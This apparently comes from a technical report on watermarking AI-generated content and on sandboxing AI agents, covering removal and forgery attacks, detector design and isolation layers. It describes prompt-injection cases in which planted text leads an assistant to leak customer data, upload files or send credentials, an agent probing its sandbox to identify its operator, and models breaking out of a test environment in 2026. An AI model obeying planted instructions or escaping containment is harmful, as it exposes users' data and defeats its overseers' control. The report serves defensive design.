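Better engineering could improve these results, but only up to a limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a strong watermark as one that no attacker with realistic computing power can remove without clearly lowering the quality of the content. It proves that strong watermarks are impossible under four conditions.

- The detector rarely flags content that has nothing to do with its key.
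- The attacker can tell whether a new picture meets the original request at least as well as the old one.
- The attacker can make random small changes, such as repainting a patch, and each change has some minimum chance of keeping the quality.
- A long enough series of such changes can lead from any good picture to any other, without getting stuck in a fixed cycle.

The attacker makes one small change after another and undoes any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the result no longer depends on the starting picture. Because the attacker never used the secret key, the final picture is also unrelated to the key, so a detector with a false positive rate of 1% will flag it only about 1% of the time.

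Under the basic theorem, the attacker's success rate is about (1 − false positive rate) / 2, or 49.5% in this case. The rate is halved because the fourth condition has to hold only for pictures of at least median quality. If it holds for nearly all pictures, the success rate approaches 99%. The attacker doesn't need to know which scheme the provider uses, and can use a weaker model than the provider's.

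The final picture may look quite different from the first, so the attack suits a fraudster who wants any convincing picture of a politician taking a bribe, but not someone who needs to keep a particular picture, such as one that is already famous. The theorem does not rule out watermarks that resist only a specified set of changes. Zhang and colleagues call these weak watermarks and consider them useful for keeping AI content out of training data and for making deception harder.

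Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on two image watermarks, with 100 accepted changes per picture. For one of them, Stable Signature, the average probability that such a strong signal would arise by chance rose from about 0.000006 to 0.059, too high to count as detection by the usual standards. GPT-4 slightly preferred the original pictures. The researchers call the image results preliminary because the model that repainted the pictures was not much weaker than the one that made them.

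Defenders have most reason to dispute the second condition, that the attacker can judge quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a picture is easier than making one and will get easier as models improve. But Google found that automatic scores miss flaws that people see at once, and an attacker who checks hundreds of changes will want to use them. Defenders can also question the fourth condition, because the theorem doesn't establish how many changes a real picture needs. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim instead to make attacks too expensive to carry out in large numbers.

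### Traces that removal leaves behind

An attack can also leave detectable traces in a picture that looks good to the attacker. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026) argue in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* that an attacker wants the picture to pass as ordinary, so deleting the mark achieves little if the deletion is detectable. Ateniese also helped prove the impossibility theorem.

Researchers trained a separate detector for each of six removal methods, using ordinary images and images processed with that method. Each detector caught at least 99% of the processed images, with a false positive rate of about 1%. The researchers then ran five of the methods on 150 watermarked images each and counted how many results met three conditions at once.

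| Type of removal | Mark gone | Close to the original | Escaped the trace detector | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated pixel changes | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Redrawing with close guidance | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding noise and redrawing | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Changing the estimated starting noise | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Many small repainted patches | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

The last row shows the attack from the impossibility theorem. It removed every watermark, as predicted, but left a trace in 149 of the 150 pictures. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires the attacked picture to be of good quality but not to be free of traces or close to the original. The result makes the theorem less alarming for anyone who can check for traces as well as for the watermark.

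However, each detector was trained on the method it was looking for, so a new method might go unnoticed until somebody trains a detector for it. Ordinary compression also makes the traces of the pixel-changing attack harder to detect. At JPEG quality 75, a plausible setting for a website, the detector found about 75% of the processed pictures instead of nearly all. With false positives limited to 0.1%, it found only about 28%. Goonatilake and Ateniese also show that a remover could, in principle, leave no trace.

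A trace is also weaker evidence than a watermark, because it indicates that someone processed the picture in a certain way, and a genuine photograph processed that way would show the same trace. A newspaper that finds one has good reason to ask where the picture came from, but shouldn't report that AI made it.

### Why forgery can do more harm than removal

A picture whose watermark has been removed looks like the billions that never had one, and a missing mark proves nothing either way. Forging a mark does more damage because it undermines positive results, which people do rely on. Suppose a detector recognises 99.7% of the assistant's pictures and wrongly flags 0.1% of others. A positive result is then about 1,000 times as likely for a picture from the assistant as for any other. Removing the mark from 1% of the assistant's pictures would hardly change that ratio, but forging it on 1% of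 the genuine photographs whose origin people dispute would reduce the ratio for those photographs to about 90.

Forgery also has different victims, because a forged watermark can discredit genuine photographs and make the company appear responsible for an abusive picture that its assistant never produced. The company would find it hard to prove otherwise, since it plans to keep no record of what users generate.

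If the assistant watermarked every photograph it edited, the easiest way to make a genuine one look AI-generated would be to upload it and ask for a trivial correction. The user would get it back with an authentic watermark, without needing a technical attack. The company's decision to leave minor edits unmarked therefore protects genuine photographs and also follows the EU's guidelines.

Google trains its encoder to counter technical forgery by making each mark depend on the picture's content, so a mark copied onto another picture is less likely to work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest accepting a picture only if it carries the right message and matches a stored fingerprint. This would stop most forgeries, but it would bring the storage and privacy problems that led Google to reject keeping such records.

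*Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes another way for artists to prove that they made a picture. The method derives a diffusion model's starting noise from the artist's public identity, the prompt and some random bits. To claim a picture, the artist reveals these inputs so that anyone can regenerate it and compare. A rival can add a watermark to a finished picture, but to claim it with this method, they would have to find inputs that include their own identity and produce nearly the same picture. In tests with Stable Diffusion, Lee and colleagues put the chance of this at no more than 2⁻⁵⁰ per attempt, assuming they are right about how similar random pictures are. The method can't help the company deny a false claim of authorship.

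### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it themselves, so the user controls every step, including the watermark. They can leave out a separate encoder that adds the mark, or replace marked starting noise with ordinary noise. Stable Signature puts the mark into the part of the model that turns the latent into pixels, so every picture has it by default, but someone with the weights can retrain or replace that part. For a fraudster with a decent computer, using an unmarked model is easier than any of the attacks above.

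Open models also weaken the watermarks on closed models' output. The attackers in Zhu and colleagues' study used a public diffusion model as their stand-in, and the attack in the impossibility theorem needs only a model good enough to repaint small patches. Both attacks will improve as open models do, without extra effort from the attacker.

Publishing the watermarking software has a similar effect, because attackers can run the decoder on their own computers and avoid the query limits that can protect a public detector. Gowal and colleagues consider removal so easy then that it becomes more important to prevent forgery, for example by deriving each message from a private key.

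The company can still use an open-weight image model for its assistant, as long as it runs the model on its own servers. It should add the watermark there, after generating the picture and before sending it to the user, with an encoder and keys that users cannot access. If it later offers a version that runs on users' devices, it should assume that some users will turn the watermark off.

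## Running a detector and reading its answer

The operator of a watermark detector decides how high a score must be to count as positive, who may use the detector, what users see and what records to keep.

### Setting the threshold

For image watermarks, Gowal and colleagues compare each new picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked and n known to be marked. They avoid formulas that assume the bits of a message behave like fair coin flips, because the bits usually don't.

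```
p0 = (1 + number of unmarked examples scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)
p1 = (1 + number of marked examples scoring no higher) / (n + 1)
```

A small p0 means the score is unusually high for an unmarked picture, and a small p1 means it is unusually low for a marked one. Suppose n is 9,999 and four unmarked examples score at least as high as the new picture. Then p0 is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, and an operator who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% would report a mark. As with SynthID-Text's threshold, the false positive rate holds only if the pictures people submit resemble the examples.

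Having both numbers also lets the operator report a mark when only p0 is small, no mark when only p1 is small, and "uncertain" otherwise. A picture that has lost half its signal to compression might be reported as uncertain. Google's public detector returns only two results, so "not detected" covers both a clear negative and one that fell just short of detection.

Old marks make the threshold harder to set. Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider can update its detector at any time, but pictures already in circulation keep their old marks, so the detector must look for several versions. Checking for old versions, old keys or separate marks from many companies adds to the risk of a false positive. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines 100 companies that run the same open model, each with its own key, so that a reader would have to query 100 detectors.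 If each detector had an independent 1% false positive rate, an unmarked text would get at least one positive result 63% of the time. To keep the total near 1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.01%.

### How often a flag is right

The share of flags that are correct depends on how many of the checked passages are watermarked. The table uses OpenAI's results for textGrain and assumes 1,000 checked passages and a false positive rate of 1%.

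| | 50 marked | 10 marked | 50 marked, then edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| Correct flags | 40 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Wrong flags | 9.5 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 45% | 47% |
| Share of unflagged passages that are marked | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.2% |

The 17% comes from passages twice as long as those used for the 80%, so results for short edited passages would probably be even worse than those in the last column.

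When a detector flags a passage, the odds that the passage is watermarked are multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. For unedited text, that ratio is 80. In the first column, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 80 to 19, or about four to one. If a teacher already had good reason to put the odds for an essay at even, the same flag would raise them to 80 to one. Checking one suspicious essay is therefore much safer than scanning a whole year group and accusing everyone the detector flags.

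A stricter threshold helps with scanning. Suppose it reduced the false positive rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 60%. Of 50 marked passages, the detector would correctly flag 30, and it would wrongly flag about one unmarked passage. That would make 97% of its flags right, but it would miss 20 marked passages instead of 10.

Even a low false positive rate produces many mistakes when a public service handles many requests. Google says people make a million verification requests a day through its various tools (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). If half of those requests concerned unmarked files, a rate of 0.1% would mean 500 wrong flags a day. In its guidance for the public portal, Google acknowledges false positives "in very rare cases" but gives no rate.

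### What an open detector gives an attacker

With an open detector, a reader can check a suspicious picture without asking permission, and a website can build the check into its own pages. But an attacker can also test edits against the detector.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much this helps. They generated watermarked answers averaging 360 tokens and tried to remove the watermark, either by having a model reword the whole text or by changing 10% of the words. They also tried to forge a watermark on human-written answers. The table gives attack success rates for Aaronson's method with one key, at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

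| What the attacker sees | Removal by rewording | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rewording | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Yes or no | 81.4% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72.2% | 20.8% | 56.3% |

An attacker mainly learns from a yes-or-no answer when to stop rewording the text. This helps them remove the watermark somewhat more often and keep the text closer to the original, but it hardly helps with forgery. Scores for individual tokens make both attacks much easier. A single precise score for the whole text is nearly as dangerous, because the attacker can remove one token and see how the score changes. Operators of public detectors should therefore not show an exact probability.

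These results weaken the usual case for secrecy, since ordinary rewording already removed the mark 70% of the time without any detector. Meta's TextSeal method has two keys and picks one at random for each token. Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, propose that a provider release a detector for one key and keep the other private. In unaltered text, the two keys should give similar scores. An attacker who uses the public detector to raise or lower one score creates a gap between them, and the provider can test whether that gap is too large to be chance.

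In the experiments, the strongest forgery attack worked on almost all the texts, but the private test detected most of the forgeries. The public would still see a false "yes" until the provider ran that test and announced the result. The public detector also uses only half the signal, which is a serious drawback for short texts.

Operators can also make repeated testing harder. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) recommends limiting queries, watching for unusual patterns and verifying users' identities so that one attacker can't open hundreds of accounts. It also proposes a defence based on differential privacy, a family of methods that add random noise to answers. This defence makes forgery much harder but is less effective against removal.

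### Two decisions in October 2026

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would restrict its new text detector to approved users. The next day, Google opened its SynthID Detector to anyone who signs in.

| | Google's SynthID Detector | OpenAI's image and audio check | OpenAI's text detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Anyone who signs in | Anyone | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
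| What it covers | Images, video and audio marked by Google, OpenAI, Nvidia or Kakao | Images and audio from OpenAI's tools | Text from OpenAI's models |
| What it looks for | SynthID watermark | SynthID watermark, or signed metadata in images | textGrain watermark |
| Limits on use | Daily limits, no bulk checks by software | Software access available, with higher limits on application | Approval case by case |

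Google had tested the portal with selected journalists and researchers since 2025, when it argued in *SynthID Detector* that it was vital to "broaden access to transparency tools". Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, says the wider opening is meant to help people identify content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Rijo reports that OpenAI kept the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

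Both companies let the public check pictures and sound. Google's portal accepts 20 file formats but no text, although Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Some of the caution about text is justified, because text marks have proved much less reliable than SynthID's image mark in the companies' own tests.

Restricting access to a detector limits how many people can act on its mistakes or discover them, but doesn't make it more accurate. OpenAI plans to release its watermarking technology as open source. Outsiders could then study the method, but they would still need access to OpenAI's detector to measure how it performs with the company's keys.

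Anthropic has taken a similar approach to text. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark detector is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, police, journalists, researchers and schools, while anyone can check the signed metadata in files. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) reports that the investor Bill Gurley objected in August that if only Anthropic could read the mark, it would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor". Anthropic said then that it would release a free public detection service. Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for the mark in late November. Byrne (2026) reports in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that Aaronson was "disappointed" by the lack of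 effective public tools.

Businesses can also use a separate Google service that looks for AI content from Google and other popular models. According to InfoQ (2026), it analyses noise patterns and other traces in the pixels, which makes it a forensic classifier, so a company that gets a positive result should not report finding a watermark.

### Records and disputes

Google deletes each file from the portal after returning the result but keeps a signature of it for 24 hours. Such a signature could help an operator notice someone submitting slightly altered copies of the same picture. OpenAI's text detector does not identify the user who generated a passage or reveal their prompts.

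Deleting submissions protects the people who make them, but it leaves someone who disputes a result with nothing to examine. Whoever runs the check should therefore keep the exact text or file, the date, the detector's name, version and answer, and the false positive rate at the threshold used. The person disputing the result needs all of these to have someone else repeat the check.

People without access to a restricted detector may be unable to repeat the check. A school may qualify for Anthropic's preview, but a student cannot join just because a teacher has accused them. OpenAI and Anthropic explain the limits of a result on their help pages, but they describe no procedure for disputing one. The company with the assistant could do better by letting anyone accused on the basis of its watermark send in the passage and get a written answer from a person.

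Running the detector again on a flagged text can reveal a clerical error but not a chance match, because the same text will normally get the same score. It is more useful to run it on several older pieces by the same writer, on similar subjects, from before the assistant existed. If the detector flags those too, it is probably reacting to common phrases in that kind of writing. Drafts and a conversation about the work can also help, and neither depends on the detector.

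### What the answer means for a teacher, a newsroom and a court

People worried about false accusations long before text watermarks became common. In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users and found that 69% expected cheating detection technology to lead to false accusations, according to a report quoted by Willison (2024). In another survey that month, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. These surveys measured attitudes, so they do not show whether people interpret a detector's answer correctly. An operator could find out by showing sample results to a few dozen users and asking what they would do next.

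A teacher who gets a positive result can conclude that a particular company's model probably processed some of the text, but not that the student cheated. Anthropic lists proofreading, translation and summarising among the innocent explanations, although The Next Web notes that a light grammar check will probably leave no detectable mark. Translation is the most troubling case. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, Claude will have chosen every word of the text the student hands in, and whether that breaks the rules depends on the assignment.

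A teacher learns very little from a negative result, because the student may have reworded the text or used a model that doesn't watermark its output. The teacher's own judgement is also unreliable. CEPA, a policy institute, cites an experiment at the University of Reading in which 94% of exam answers written entirely by AI went undetected. A teacher who needs to know what students can do would learn more from supervised work or a few questions about the essay.

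A positive result from Google's portal means an AI tool using SynthID probably generated or edited the file. An editor cannot conclude that the event in the picture never happened, because someone may have used the tool to remove a lamp post from a genuine photograph. For video and audio, the portal identifies the marked segments, which can reveal a generated voice over real footage. OpenAI also warns that its check does not confirm that a file is accurate, unedited or in its correct context. Before publishing, the newsroom still has to find the original and ask who took it.

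A negative result does not mean a picture is genuine, especially since the portal covers only four companies' marks. The European Broadcasting Union also tells journalists about tools that are said to remove SynthID marks. Google recommends checking the highest-quality copy available, so the newsroom should ask its source for the original file instead of uploading a screenshot.

Courts have the most reason to be cautious. A false positive rate of 1% does not mean that a flagged document is 99% likely to carry the watermark, as the 81% and 45% in the example show. A court would need error rates for documents of the same kind and length, tested with the provider's actual keys, and the other side's expert should be able to repeat the test. Even a reliable positive would connect the document to a company's model without identifying who used it. Brookings, a US think tank, expected watermarks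 to be "of limited use in high-stakes settings". A detected watermark could still give investigators reason to look for stronger evidence, such as a valid signed record or the provider's account logs. A court should not accept a negative result as proof that a person wrote the document.

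## Building a sandbox for a generative AI system

A sandbox limits what the assistant's code can do while it runs, which red teaming and watermarking don't do. It has to cover the code the model writes, the tools the model calls, and test runs with the model's safeguards switched off.

### What needs confining

The scripts an AI assistant writes are the clearest case for sandboxing, because the assistant runs them before anyone has read them, and a web page planted by an attacker may have influenced what they do.

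Tools are easy to overlook because they often run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes this arrangement in Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work. Cowork runs the model's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Tools the user installs run directly on the user's computer, partly because some need to reach other programs there. The virtual machine does not limit these tools, so each one needs its own narrow permissions, such as permission to read a database but not change it.

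Test runs include those of the unfiltered copy of the assistant that two of the company's testers use. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that research runs often lack the safeguards of released products. After its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, OpenAI began requiring high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

The model usually runs outside the sandbox, on servers with specialised chips that often belong to another company. A program called the agent loop sends the conversation to the model, receives the next command, passes it to the sandbox and returns the output to the model. This separation keeps the sandbox small and disposable, but it also means the sandbox does not protect the model's weights from theft. Shutting down the sandbox stops the code but not the model, which may go on calling other tools, so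 an emergency stop has to end the agent loop too. Because the code's output goes back to the model, the sandbox cannot prevent an instruction planted in that output from reaching the model.

Anthropic first ran Cowork's agent loop inside the virtual machine, but the assistant could not respond when the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop outside, left the code inside, and judged the effect on security to be minimal. One advantage of the first design was that no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to run a command unconfined. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has such a process, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can cause it to run a command unconfined.

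### Layers of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and network connections, which programs request through system calls. The layers described below differ mainly in how much of the host computer's kernel the confined code can reach.

| Layer | How it confines code | What it shares with the host | Cost in speed | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | The kernel refuses access to folders that are not on a list | The whole kernel | About 6 ms to start, including process limits | Short commands on a programmer's own computer |
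| Process limits | Cap memory and the number of processes, and block some system calls | The whole kernel | Included above | Runaway scripts; an extra layer inside other sandboxes |
| Container | Gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and the network | The whole kernel | About 300 ms to start | Code that staff have reviewed |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A separate program answers the code's system calls | A small part of the kernel | About 200 ms to start; file reads 20–40% slower | Untrusted code that does little file work |
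| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The code has its own kernel on minimal virtual hardware | The physical machine and the software that divides it | About 100 ms to start; slower disk and network | Untrusted code from many customers |
| Full virtual machine | The same, with more virtual devices | The same | Usually seconds or more to start | Desktop programs, or a different operating system |
| Machine with no network | No connection to any other machine | Only what people carry to it | Slow transfers by hand | Tests of the most dangerous abilities |

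Wang and Zheng (2026) report the start-up times down to the microVM in *Sandlock*, and they built the tool behind the 6 ms figure. The tool, also called Sandlock, uses two Linux features that do not need administrator rights: Landlock, which lets a program permanently give up access to folders, and seccomp, which filters its system calls. Wang and Zheng do not claim that it protects against bugs in the kernel. They consider its memory limits suitable for faulty code but weaker than the kernel's own limits against code that is trying to exhaust the machine.

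A container adds separation but still relies on the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that one kernel flaw is enough for an escape, and recommends gVisor or a lightweight virtual machine (microVM) for generated code. With gVisor, a program called Sentry acts as the kernel. When the code tries to open a file, Sentry handles the request and makes only a limited range of system calls to the host. In a microVM, code that breaks the kernel controls only the virtual machine, and must still break the software running that machine to reach the host.

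Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products with default settings. While running the same data-analysis script, the container product made 62 different system calls to the host, gVisor made 41 and the Firecracker product, E2B, made 13. They also tested whether code could reach 14 kernel features that attackers have used in past break-outs. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in the container and 12 in Arrakis, another microVM product. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM it may belong to the guest's own kernel, so these counts do not prove that Arrakis is weaker than a container, but they are a reason to check a product's settings as well as its type. The age of its software also matters. The default copy of Firecracker in the self-hosted version of E2B had not been updated for 399 days.

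Most of these delays are small compared with the wait for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection, while a model takes 500 to 3,000 ms to reply. Start-up time adds up if every command gets a new sandbox. Starting a new container for each of 40 commands would take about 12 seconds in total, compared with 0.3 seconds for one container used for the whole job.

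Loading software packages can take much longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) started a container with three common packages from an image that the machine had not stored. This took 17.4 seconds, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of memory with the packages already loaded, avoids this delay. It took about 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, so a 100 MB snapshot takes about 0.63 seconds. One snapshot with every package would be slow to restore, so Readie keeps several small ones and picks the one with the lowest predicted total time for each script. It then runs the script in a fresh container, which it destroys afterwards.

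Virtual machines on one computer still share its processor. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes attacks that infer another program's data from how long operations take. A company whose customers have very sensitive data can give each customer its own physical machine.

A machine with no network connection removes that risk and most others, but it is impractical for the assistant because it cannot call a model that runs elsewhere. It must either run an open-weight model locally or run only finished scripts.

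### How data can leak without an escape

Suppose a user asks the assistant to compare a supplier's prices with a spreadsheet that also lists the user's customers.

1. The assistant reads the supplier's web page, which contains a hidden instruction to "check each customer's discount" at a certain web address.
2. It writes a script that reads the customer list and adds each name to the end of that address.
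3. The script requests each address. The replies are useless, but the fraudster's server has now logged every name.

The file leaked without any code escaping the sandbox, because the job had permission to read the file and open web pages. The leak required private data, untrusted text and an outbound channel, a combination Wang and Zheng call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak.

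Many legitimate jobs need all three, so Wang and Zheng split such jobs into stages with different permissions. One stage could fetch the supplier's page without access to the spreadsheet, then pass the prices to a second stage that can read the spreadsheet but has no network access. The hidden instruction might still reach the second stage and distort the price comparison, but that stage could not send the customer list anywhere.

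The answer on the user's screen can also send data out. If the chat window automatically loads pictures from the web, the second stage could leak the customers' names by putting them in a picture's address. The company should block such pictures and show the full address of every link.

### Outbound access and shared services

An allowlist limits which destinations code may contact, but not what the code does there. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork. A malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's other files with the attacker's API key (a password for programs). The upload went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork has to reach, so the proxy that checks outbound requests let the files through to the attacker's account. Anthropic now thinks of each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" covering every function at that address, and its proxy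 accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

Software packages create a similar problem. Sivaraman and colleagues found that in 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions, the agent needed new packages after its first step. A company can't easily install everything in advance, so it may provide a shared service for downloading packages. If that service can reach the internet and code can make it send arbitrary requests, the code can use it to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened in the July breakout. If code can also write to the service, jobs that should be separate can exchange messages through it. A safer service is read-only and holds packages that the company has already fetched.

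OpenAI's new design blocks high-risk runs from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, but lets them use a store of cached content for specific tasks. It enforces the network rules independently in the sandbox and in the surrounding network, so a fault in one layer does not open the other.

Even a very narrow channel can reveal information about the operator. AISI blocked all outside access except to language models and asked an agent to explore its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud set-up. Its clues included domain names in network settings and security certificates. The company should therefore keep names of staff, customers and internal systems out of the sandbox's settings.

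### Credentials the code never sees

Any code in a sandbox can read a password or key stored there. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste an ordinary-looking request into Claude Code. The request included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs.

The safer design puts a placeholder in the sandbox and keeps the real key outside:

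```
code in the sandbox sends:  PLACEHOLDER-7F3A to api.example.com
the proxy checks:           may this job use this key at this address?
the proxy sends:            the real key to api.example.com
the proxy returns:          the reply, with any copy of the real key removed
```

This prevents the code from stealing the key but not from misusing it. If the key allows its holder to delete a customer database, the code can still send the deletion request through the proxy. Keys should therefore have few permissions and expire quickly.

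### Limits, logs and disposal

A time limit ends a job that is stuck or has gone off task. Spending needs a separate limit because the model runs outside the sandbox, so a cap on the sandbox's memory or processor time does not count paid calls to the model. The program that passes requests to the model is the natural place to count them. A company also needs a way to stop many jobs at once. OpenAI is building one that can halt test runs by type of agent or task.

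An agent that gains full control of its sandbox can alter any log inside it, so the log must be kept outside. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in one virtual machine and the access rules, credentials and log in another. Hardware protects each machine from the other and from the host. The agent's machine connects only to the second machine, through one channel for files and one for network traffic. In tests on a development board, file performance and the delay for short messages worsened by less than 15%, but network capacity fell by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues do not claim to detect harmful actions that the rules permit.

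Isolation can also hide activity from security teams. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their software could not monitor what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets them export event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a reused one can carry data or malicious files from one user to the next. Deleting the sandbox does not remove what the company deliberately keeps between sessions, such as the assistant's memory and the user's folder, so an instruction planted there can affect the next job.

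### Tracekit Box

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system, released in October 2026, that combines many of these measures. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. Commands, network requests and finished work can pass only through controlled connections to the host. A separate program, which the agent cannot reach, approves or refuses each command, connection and file change, and signs a record of it.

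When code requests a website on the allowlist, the proxy looks up the address and rejects private or internal addresses before it consults the signer. A site that is not on the list also needs approval from a person, who has two minutes to respond. The proxy looks up that site's address only after the person approves, because the name being looked up could carry data out. Real keys stay on the host. When the job ends, the system returns the agent's changes as a list of edits, and the signer must approve every file before the system writes any of them. Files that could run automatically later also need the user's explicit consent. A job stops after an hour unless the user sets another limit.

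The system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks in 28.5 seconds, including refusing an internal cloud address and blocking a placeholder sent in the wrong part of a request. Each check covered one example of an attack. Tests with large numbers of unusual inputs found nine faults, which Ghosh fixed. Six were in the outbound proxy, and the most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong website. Similarly, Anthropic found that gVisor and its other established isolation software held, while the proxy it had written itself failed. A company that builds its own proxy should spend much of its testing time on it.

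Ghosh acknowledges several limitations. Nobody has yet tested the sandbox with a capable agent instructed to escape, and there are no speed benchmarks. Firecracker runs without its jailer, an extra layer of confinement around the virtual machine software. Some permitted sites can relay data elsewhere, such as a package service that fetches from any address named in a request. The signed record covers what passed through the sandbox's permitted channels, but not everything the code did inside.

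### Why people switch protection off

Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 68 people who use AI coding agents, of whom 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox. Seven had stopped, and six of those seven said the security benefit was not worth the effort. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were having to set up tools and logins again (8), trouble with network connections (8) and trouble sharing files (7).

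Inconvenience was less of a factor for the 35 people who had never used a sandbox. 21 had never considered using one, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. The sample was small and a third of it worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among programmers in general.

Too many permission requests can weaken the protection they are meant to provide. Claude Code originally asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the number of requests grew. It then added a sandbox in which most commands could run without asking, which cut the number of requests by 84%. The company plans to have the assistant ask before it sends a file outside the user's folder, and users are more likely to read that question if the assistant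 rarely asks any others.

Prasakis designed SideKernel, also from October 2026, to address the survey's complaints. It runs coding agents in a microVM on a Mac. One command starts the microVM with the current folder available inside it, and the agent's login stays outside. Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other sandboxes on 23 tests, each of which checked for a useful function.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5 tests) | Set-up (9 tests) | Total |
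|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Although the totals are equal, only SideKernel lets users paste pictures into the agent's session, and only Docker Sandboxes lets them set an allowlist and see which sites the agent contacted. Prasakis, who built one of the products, also chose and ran the tests. The tests did not measure security or how easy each function was to use.

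Some of SideKernel's conveniences create risks. The agent can change or destroy anything in the current folder, and any service it starts in the sandbox automatically becomes reachable from the Mac. Users can block all outbound traffic except to Anthropic's service, but the block is off by default. SideKernel can also save installed software for later sessions, which could preserve a malicious package. It still protects the rest of the Mac better than no sandbox would, but users with private data in the current folder should turn on the network block.

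### A configuration for the assistant

The company runs the assistant's code on its own servers, so it can make the sandbox the default and spare users the set-up. Its configuration could be:

- Each job gets its own Firecracker microVM, because the code is untrusted and many customers share the servers.
- The agent loop stays outside, so the assistant can explain a crash and the company can stop it.
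- The microVM receives a copy of the folder that the user chose. The assistant applies its changes at the end and asks before it deletes anything, so a faulty script can damage only the copy.
- Code runs without administrator rights, with at most 2 GB of memory, 100 processes and ten minutes, which is enough for ordinary spreadsheets and stops runaway scripts.
- The microVM has no network card. A proxy lets code reach a read-only store of packages and nothing else, which closes the simplest route for a leak.
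- A separate tool fetches web pages, but only from addresses that the user typed or a search returned, because the model could hide private data in an address it wrote itself.
- Real keys stay outside the microVM, and the proxy adds short-lived ones, so code cannot steal a key that would work elsewhere.
- The program that calls the model ends a job after $2 of charges, because the microVM's own limits do not count them.
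- A log on another machine records every command, outbound request, file change and approval, so the agent cannot erase the evidence.
- The company destroys the microVM after each job and keeps the assistant's memory where the user can read and delete it.
- Test copies without filters run in a separate cloud account with invented data, so an escape would not reach customers' files.

Users cannot turn these protections off, but the company's own staff can weaken them. This is most likely to start with the package store, because some jobs will fail when a package is missing, and the quickest fix is to open internet access for everyone. The company should instead add the missing package, and give any wider exception an owner and an end date.

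## Checking a sandbox, and how sandboxes failed in 2026

A faulty sandbox can look like a working one. If someone leaves outbound access open by mistake, the assistant's code still runs normally, and some jobs even go better because it can download missing packages. The company has to try to get out of the sandbox and monitor what leaves it to find out whether it is sealed. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and AISI both discovered that they had done too little of this testing and monitoring.

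### A connection that should have been closed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

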